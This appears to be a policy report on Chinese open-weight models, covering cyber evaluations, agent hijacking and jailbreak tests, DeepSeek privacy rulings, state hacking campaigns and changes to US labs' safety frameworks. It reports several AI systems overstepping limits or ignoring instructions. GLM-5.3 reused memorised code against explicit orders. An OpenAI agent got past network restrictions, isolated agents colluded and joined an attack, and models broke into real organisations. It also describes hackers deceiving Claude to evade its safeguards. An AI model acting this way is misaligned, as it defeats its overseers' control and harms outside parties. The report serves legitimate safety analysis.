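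The testers ran the US models without system-level safeguards, such as the filters on the developer's own service, to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would not get the same help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. In July, someone planning a crime could in practice choose between a stronger American model with filters and a weaker Chinese model that would help.

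UK AISI and CAISI describe these findings as preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI had planned to repeat its own tests once the weights were public, but the joint assessment was still labelled preliminary after an update on 12 August.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber tests. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges. Anthropic's filters block requests about advanced attacks, so Moonshot would have obtained few answers about them. This is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills. If training on Claude's answers (distillation) explains the gap, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models, but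 only until a Chinese developer trains those skills directly.

### GLM-5.3 and the closing of the gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It then released them under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's. Running a model with these capabilities therefore takes less hardware than the size of the largest open models suggests.

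Anthropic later compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from general release in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

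In another trial, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two browser faults. The model combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of human attention. Both faults were already public, so the result matters most for people who are slow to install updates.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limits on Chinese developers, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Other evidence is consistent with its results, though. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites an estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems. The estimate came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Mythos Preview had appeared about four months before GLM-5.3. An open model did repeat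 April's jump, at least on ExploitBench.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, so the two scores cannot precisely measure the gap between the models.

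Irregular also examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in an exercise on finding vulnerabilities planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of them, the model used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, and this problem could affect many tests of this kind. Irregular has seen it in closed models too, so it does not necessarily give Chinese models an advantage. V8's code is also public, so memory may have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

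A Security, an Israeli company, avoided this problem by building new web applications for its test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted vulnerabilities in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run. Each application had only 14 vulnerabilities, so the scores differ by one vulnerability. The comparison included models from Google, OpenAI and xAI but none from Anthropic. The results suggest that open models have caught up on fairly routine security work, but provide little evidence about attacks as difficult as those in ExploitBench.

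### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

A model can also endanger the people who use it. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. If someone asks an agent to summarise their emails, for example, it could send the attacker a password.

In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, CAISI tested the models' resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the US models answered 8 percent. CAISI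 concluded that DeepSeek's weaknesses could endanger developers, consumers and US national security.

The gaps are too large to dismiss, but the announcement presented the evaluation as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", and the choice of models was narrow. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and included none from a third country. The results could not show whether DeepSeek was typical of Chinese developers, or whether an open model from France would have done better than DeepSeek's.

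The American group included one open model, gpt-oss. If the 8 percent is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most about a third of the requests. Openness alone would then not explain DeepSeek's 94 percent well, because CAISI tested how well the original safeguards resisted prompts, not whether someone could remove them.

Newer results are more mixed. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and chose the most effective one for each situation, but never succeeded in hijacking the model. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is more informative because a determined attacker would also try new methods, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

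GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The DeepSeek evaluation used different requests, so comparing the scores cannot measure progress exactly, but GLM-5.2 clearly refused more often than the DeepSeek model, which answered 94 percent of the requests it was given.

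When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose, however, it refused none of the ten tasks. A company testing its own software might make the same request, so a model that always refused would be of little use to defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic try to solve this by checking the identities of their most trusted customers, but Z.ai cannot check who has downloaded GLM-5.2.

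In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters. This is a fair comparison between buying access to Claude and running GLM-5.2 on one's own server. It does not show whether Claude's training produced better refusals than GLM-5.2's, because some of the difference may come from the filters.

Agents can also disobey their users when no attacker is involved. When Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assignment on at least 4.5 percent of the leads it was given, compared with less than 2.5 percent for the other models. Going outside the assignment would matter little to an attacker, but a security company's agent could end up probing a system that the client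 had not authorized it to test.

### Biology and terrorism

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited than the evidence on cyberattacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a confident but wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 even though it would not help anyone make a weapon.

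*Guardrails Under Test* describes an experiment by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorists' use of technology. Its staff put requests related to terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open, and graded nearly 2,500 answers, about a third of which gave meaningful help. The models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

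Tech Against Terrorism also compared the answers with what an automated web search could find. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive material that went beyond the search results. This comparison is more useful than counting refusals, although a patient person might find more than the automated search did. The organisation calls all its figures lower bounds because it used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once. That is a reasonable description of the figures for how often models comply, but the test did not measure how many people could use the answers to carry out an attack.

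### Uses in defence and safety research

Open models also help defenders, especially those who cannot send their data to another company. Security staff work with private source code, records of break-ins and lists of unfixed vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation can analyse this material with GLM-5.2 on its own systems. It then has to manage access, monitoring and testing itself, which may be too much for the small organisations that have the most trouble paying for security.

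Permissive models can be useful in an emergency. In July, GLM-5.2 analysed an attacker's code for Hugging Face after American tools had refused. Hugging Face needed a model that would work with exploits, and CAISI counted this same behaviour as a gap in GLM-5.2's safeguards. American developers could offer much the same help by giving verified defenders access with fewer restrictions, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

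DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents for each confirmed vulnerability in A Security's test, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude several parts of a full scan. A small software company could check its products far more often at DeepSeek's price. Attackers pay the same price, though, and they need to find only one fault that the company has missed.

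Some safety research is possible only with the weights. AISI has a team that studies what happens inside models, and AISI lists this work among the benefits of open release. Researchers who want to build safeguards that survive retraining also need models they can retrain. Access to the weights also makes government tests more reliable. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where Z.ai could not watch or interfere, and reproduced two of the company's published results. To measure the full ability of the American models, CAISI needed versions with the safeguards turned off.

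Defenders and researchers do not always need the newest weights. A study of how refusals work may be just as good on a year-old model, whereas an attacker gains most from capabilities that defenders have not yet prepared for. Delaying the release of weights would therefore preserve much of the research benefit, but it would preserve less of the benefit to a company that needs the latest model to find faults in its own software.

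### Openness, developers' choices and ability

Neither American nor Chinese developers can recall an open model after release, whether it is OpenAI's gpt-oss or Moonshot's Kimi K3. In late 2025, gpt-oss was about as capable in cyber tests as Kimi K2 Thinking, a leading Chinese model. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored 42.2 percent on CVE-Bench and 49.5 percent on Cybench, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 and 40.0 percent. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so the most dangerous models that nobody can recall are Chinese too, but an American open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would create the same problem.

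Developers still choose how much care to take before release, and Chinese developers differ widely. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test, with China's MiniMax close behind. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that the difference between open and closed models "is not the fault line". But only four of the 27 models were closed, and the conclusion applies only to models with intact safeguards. Two models altered to remove their refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

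Kimi K3's compliance with requests for help with attacks reflects Moonshot's choices as well as the model's openness. Moonshot still controlled access to the model when the British and American testers examined it, because it had not yet published the weights. It could have added filters to its own service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although these would not have affected copies downloaded later.

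The most useful missing test would compare American, European and Chinese open models of similar ability, both as released and after the same attempt to remove their safeguards. Differences between the released versions would reflect the developers' choices. If the altered models all behaved alike, it would matter much less how carefully each developer had trained its model to refuse requests. CAISI tested no altered models in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Anthropic did alter GLM-5.3 and found that it could weaken the model's refusals while the model still performed most of its normal tasks, but it has not published a comparison across countries.

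If refusals do not last, an open developer's main remaining option is to make the model less capable of harm. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but does not eliminate the risk. A user with suitable data could train some of the skills back in. The same knowledge also helps defenders find and repair faults, so removing too much of it weakens one of the better arguments for publishing the model.

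## What the record of real use shows about data and misuse

Laboratory tests found that several Chinese models would help with attacks, but the tests could not measure how often people used them that way. Evidence of real use comes mainly from data protection authorities, which have examined DeepSeek's app, and from companies that investigate break-ins. The privacy findings are fairly clear, but misuse is harder to judge because the companies best able to observe it sell closed models and see only how their own customers use them.

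### Regulators and DeepSeek's app

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of R1, to stop processing Italian users' data. When questioned, DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The app was not available in Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still use the website, so the authority applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its grounds included DeepSeek's failure to cooperate, which breaches Article 31, and a privacy policy published only in English, as datenschutz notizen explains. The order has no end date and, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, lasts until DeepSeek has fixed every problem the investigation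 found.

South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent between 15 January and 15 February 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek sent the full text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface. The regulator replied that these improvements did not require sending entire prompts.

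DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, two weeks before South Korea's regulator published its findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The regulator told the company to delete the exported data, publish a Korean privacy policy and appoint a local representative, IAPP reports. New downloads had stopped in February, and the app returned to South Korean stores at the end of April.

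The Berlin commissioner's case is based on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for personal data sent to countries, such as China, whose laws the EU has not recognised as adequate. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet this requirement or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

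Apple and Google had to review the notice but could decide for themselves whether to block the app. Thirteen months later, Ferrari's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026) mentions the request but no removal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated disputes about data law, since an app could end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

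In early 2025 Australia and several US agencies barred DeepSeek's app from official devices on security grounds. Governments can impose such bans without proving a privacy violation, but the bans do not stop employees from using DeepSeek on their own phones.

None of the three regulators reported finding that the Chinese state had read users' prompts. The Berlin commissioner relied on the extensive access that Chinese law gives the authorities and the lack of effective legal remedies for DeepSeek's users. After the South Korean findings, China's Foreign Ministry denied that Beijing asks companies to collect or store data illegally. A secret request to DeepSeek would leave little for a foreign regulator to find, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

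American providers have run into the same European rules. Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 (Fortune, *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, 2025). Conversations on American servers can also reach outsiders. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The order came in a public court case, an important protection that DeepSeek's German users lack in China. But ChatGPT has the same basic drawback as DeepSeek's app for a company that wants no outsider to hold its data.

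### Who runs the server

According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. The regulators' findings fit her argument, because they all concern data that DeepSeek's own service collected. Ferrari notes that the measures do not apply to a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. In June 2026 Microsoft said it was considering a version of DeepSeek V4, hosted on its own cloud, for its Copilot Cowork agent. Users of that agent would send their documents to Microsoft rather than to DeepSeek.

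On privacy alone, a Chinese open model can be a better choice than an American closed one. Lohn (2026) told a congressional advisory commission that major US companies use Chinese models because these can run on the companies' own servers, so they don't have to send sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

Sacks's argument is about where the data goes, but a model running on a server in the United States can still write bad code or give slanted answers. Ferrari adds that someone could tamper with a model after its release. One company may have distilled the copy on a laptop from a larger model, another may have compressed it, and a third may have retrained it. Usually nobody keeps a record of these steps. A business can reduce this risk by downloading the weights from the original developer and checking that the file is unaltered.

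Some companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own servers. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that people greatly underestimate how many do so. Willison attributes this to the secrecy of the training data, because outsiders can't rule out that a model will insert backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) into the code it writes. The same doubt applies to any model with secret training data, including Claude and GPT, though a US company may have more legal recourse against an American developer.

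A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own server can keep its patients' records from outsiders, but the same control lets a criminal hide an attack.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

The most detailed account of misuse so far concerns an espionage campaign in October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China. Over eleven days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. It mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

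The models operated through ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides a break-in into tasks. A human operator set the goals and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes one attack on a Greek government body. The operator supplied a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, containing keys that the body had probably never changed. The agent used those keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes. It then found network settings in an email and used them with another stolen key to reach the internal network.

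A skilled person could have done all this, but much more slowly. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). Price probably matters too. In one break-in, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost just under $200 at DeepSeek V4 Flash's launch price of $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $7,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its July price. These figures leave out discounts for repeated text, and the group may have used a different DeepSeek model.

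The number of successful break-ins is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine organisations, but told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, a figure that includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

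Other reports suggest that Vapor Panda is not alone. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI (Deccan Chronicle, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). AI may not have caused all the increase, and TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. Deepwatch describes another campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which suspected Chinese state hackers planned with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran commands with Anthropic's Claude Code.

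ARTEX has spread to criminals as well. Google has seen extortion gangs use it since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and Microsoft found it in attacks by a second group aligned with China. ARTEX also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so finding it on a victim's network does not prove that the attacker used a Chinese model. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of this misuse, but copies still circulate.

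It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights itself. CrowdStrike calls the other model "another commercial LLM", which suggests that the group may have paid for access to both. If so, DeepSeek or another host had records of the attacks and could have closed the account. The case would then be evidence of poor monitoring by that host, and only indirectly an argument against publishing weights.

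### Attacks that used closed American models

Chinese state hackers have also used American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

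Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude's mistakes slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check what it told them.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done this if the group had been running an open model on its own computers. But Claude's safeguards did not stop the group from breaking in, and Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other security companies would need to check its report.

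Google and OpenAI have found misuse of their own services too. A Chinese group known as Mustang Panda used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and separatist organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google took action against the group, whose campaign included similar targets in Pakistan soon after this research. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on covert operations to influence the American debate about AI and data centres. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the operators were working on behalf of Beijing. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) notes that they used OpenAI's own models.

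### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

Every request to Claude, Gemini or GPT passes through computers that the model's provider or a partner controls, so these companies can search their records for signs of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on records of Gemini use and on investigations of break-ins. No developer has such records for downloaded copies of its models.

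Investigators usually learn about attacks with downloaded models only from victims' networks or from the attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's instructions because the group's server sometimes exposed them. In another campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the model ran on the attackers' control server, and the program on the victims' machines contained no AI. Researchers who studied a campaign in Taiwan could not determine which model its agents used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*.

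Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 100 attacks with Claude and 100 with downloaded copies of DeepSeek. Anthropic notices 40 of the attacks that used Claude, and outside investigators find another five that used Claude and five that used DeepSeek. The public would see 45 reports about Claude and five about DeepSeek, although criminals had misused both equally often. A small number of reports about open models is therefore very weak evidence of how often people misuse them.

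CrowdStrike found one set of cases without using a provider's records, which avoids part of this problem. Between May and August 2026, four hacking groups left their AI systems openly accessible on the web. One operated in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. They often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. One group broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina.

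This suggests that Claude appears in the record not only because Anthropic monitors its use. Some criminals seem to prefer a more capable model even if they have to deceive it and risk losing their accounts. But four groups are a tiny sample, and people careless enough to leave a server open may also be less likely to set up a model of their own.

Publicity can distort the record in the other direction. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes, and a Chinese group using a Chinese model is more newsworthy than a petty criminal using an old version of Llama.

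### Data that would give a fairer count

Companies that investigate break-ins could record whether the attacker in each case used AI, which model it was and who hosted it. They would also have to publish how many cases were unknown and how many break-ins they examined in total. CrowdStrike has started counting attacks that used AI agents, and found about 45 in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time it published its report. These figures would be more useful if they were broken down by model.

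Anthropic could also say how many of the groups that CrowdStrike found using Claude it had already caught. If it had caught nearly all of them, its own reports would be a good guide to how much Claude is misused. If it had missed most of them, misuse of closed models would be much more common than those reports suggest. But comparing two independently collected lists would need far more than four groups to give a reliable estimate.

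DeepSeek, Moonshot and the American companies that host their models could publish how many accounts they close for hacking per trillion tokens served. Those figures would cover misuse of hosted open models. Misuse of private copies is harder to measure, but researchers could set up decoy servers that attract automated attackers and record their commands. Models differ in how they write commands and react to unexpected text, so a large enough collection of commands might reveal which models attackers use.

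To judge the effect of open models, we also need to know what attackers would have done without them. Vapor Panda could have connected ARTEX to Claude, and Anthropic might then have noticed the attacks and closed the account. The most useful evidence would come from following groups after a closed provider bans them. If most open new accounts, open models add little to the danger. If they move to DeepSeek and continue at the same pace, a ban achieves much less.

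## How developers' safety commitments changed under competition

Developers decide how long to test a model and which protections to add before attackers can use it. Outsiders see little of this work, and the best public record of it is in developers' safety frameworks. These are published rules on which protections a model's capabilities require before the developer trains it further or releases it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks since DeepSeek released R1, and both now make some precautions depend on what rivals do. Theoretical models of AI races predict a similar change when a developer's lead shrinks, but neither company named a Chinese rival as the reason.

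### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

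If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's public summary of the clause, "we may adjust our requirements", drew criticism.

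An open-weight rival fits this clause especially well, because almost any downloaded model with High capabilities would lack the filters and monitoring that OpenAI runs. OpenAI could then drop several of its own protections and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI could still argue that a looser filter adds little danger once anyone can download a model that helps with attacks. A release like GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, could support that argument.

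Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger from models that other companies have already released. OpenAI does not have to announce when this factor changes the result. A competitor's carelessness could therefore lower the standard for an ordinary release without anyone outside the company knowing.

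OpenAI did not say whether it had Chinese or American rivals in mind. It published the framework twelve weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and cited a growing number of labs and "continual frontier AI proliferation" among its reasons for the update. That description fits DeepSeek, xAI and Meta. OpenAI also wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards. DeepSeek's weaker models presumably couldn't either, so the clause looks more like preparation for a future rival than a response to R1.

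### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause and call the next version of the policy the most significant update so far.

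That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, which an appendix sets out:

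| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, contains the risk well | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can |
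| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

As a working definition, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The table leaves out the situation people fear most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. A Chinese lab could release Anthropic from its first promise by catching up, and from its second by taking too few precautions. OpenAI or xAI could do the same, and in February OpenAI was a much closer competitor than any Chinese lab. Anthropic does not say how many months count as a "significant lead", so outsiders cannot tell whether the first promise would still apply if a Chinese lab were four months behind.

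Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and some of the strictest measures were too hard for one company to take alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It did not list China as a reason. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen", so by its own account it made the change in anticipation of that situation.

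Anthropic is usually willing to name China, and in May 2026 it published a paper on the danger of losing the lead to Chinese labs. Its failure to mention China in February is therefore weak evidence that it was thinking of developers in general. China may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic complained that the government was putting AI competitiveness ahead of safety rules, and American officials often justify that priority by pointing to China. If Congress had required every American lab to take the same precautions, Anthropic would have had less reason to give up a promise that bound only itself.

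The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks this explanation oversimplifies but "doesn't seem wrong", and reports that many people who follow the company believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise, but the policy became stricter in other ways, with several smaller promises that outsiders can check more easily. The company promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to have outsiders review those reports in some circumstances.

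A further revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect nine days before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, still had an appendix on competitors.

### Pauses after Kimi K3

If Chinese competition left American labs no room to slow down, the weeks after Kimi K3's launch on 17 July should have been a bad time for restraint. Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work:

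- **7 August:** OpenAI says that its unreleased Astra model may reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and pauses internal work on it that does not meet stricter controls, Reuters reports.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces that it has paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.
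- **31 August:** Anthropic discloses that it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- **By 25 September:** OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Five days earlier, an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.
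- **28 September:** The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters adds that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

The main trigger was the companies' own accidents. OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, which GLM-5.2 helped to investigate. METR, which tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages during a cyber evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

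These pauses show that developers can stop work while a Chinese rival is catching up, but competition may still have shortened them. A two-week pause is only about an eighth of the best open models' recent four-month lag. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because its closest competitor, Anthropic, had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news came out. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked outsiders, so it also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. Releasing a model that ignored its limits could have been bad for business even if OpenAI had no concern for safety.

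### Amodei's plan and the size of the lead

On 12 September, between the two sets of OpenAI pauses, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet.

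Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. In the first step he proposes, each frontier developer gives independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which may need government help because of competition law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

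According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would move ahead if they slowed any further. He therefore repeats his call for chip controls. He believes that these controls and better protection of model weights could together widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also still wants action against distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

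*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that projects associated with the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That claim is at odds with the event that prompted the essay, an American company's failure to control its agents. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague, because a country could have the best model on a test and still be behind in robotics, factories or cyber defence. He also warns that Beijing might respond to a growing American advantage by acting before it became permanent, perhaps against Taiwan.

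An opinion column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, applies Roussel and colleagues' race model to Amodei's essay. It argues that Amodei describes a case in which the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. In the model, the follower stops racing because its fear of catastrophe grows, not because it runs short of chips. The column criticizes the essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. If that reading of the model is right, convincing Chinese leaders that AI might escape control would do more for safety than another round of export controls. Amodei could reply that chip controls matter because nobody knows how to convince those leaders.

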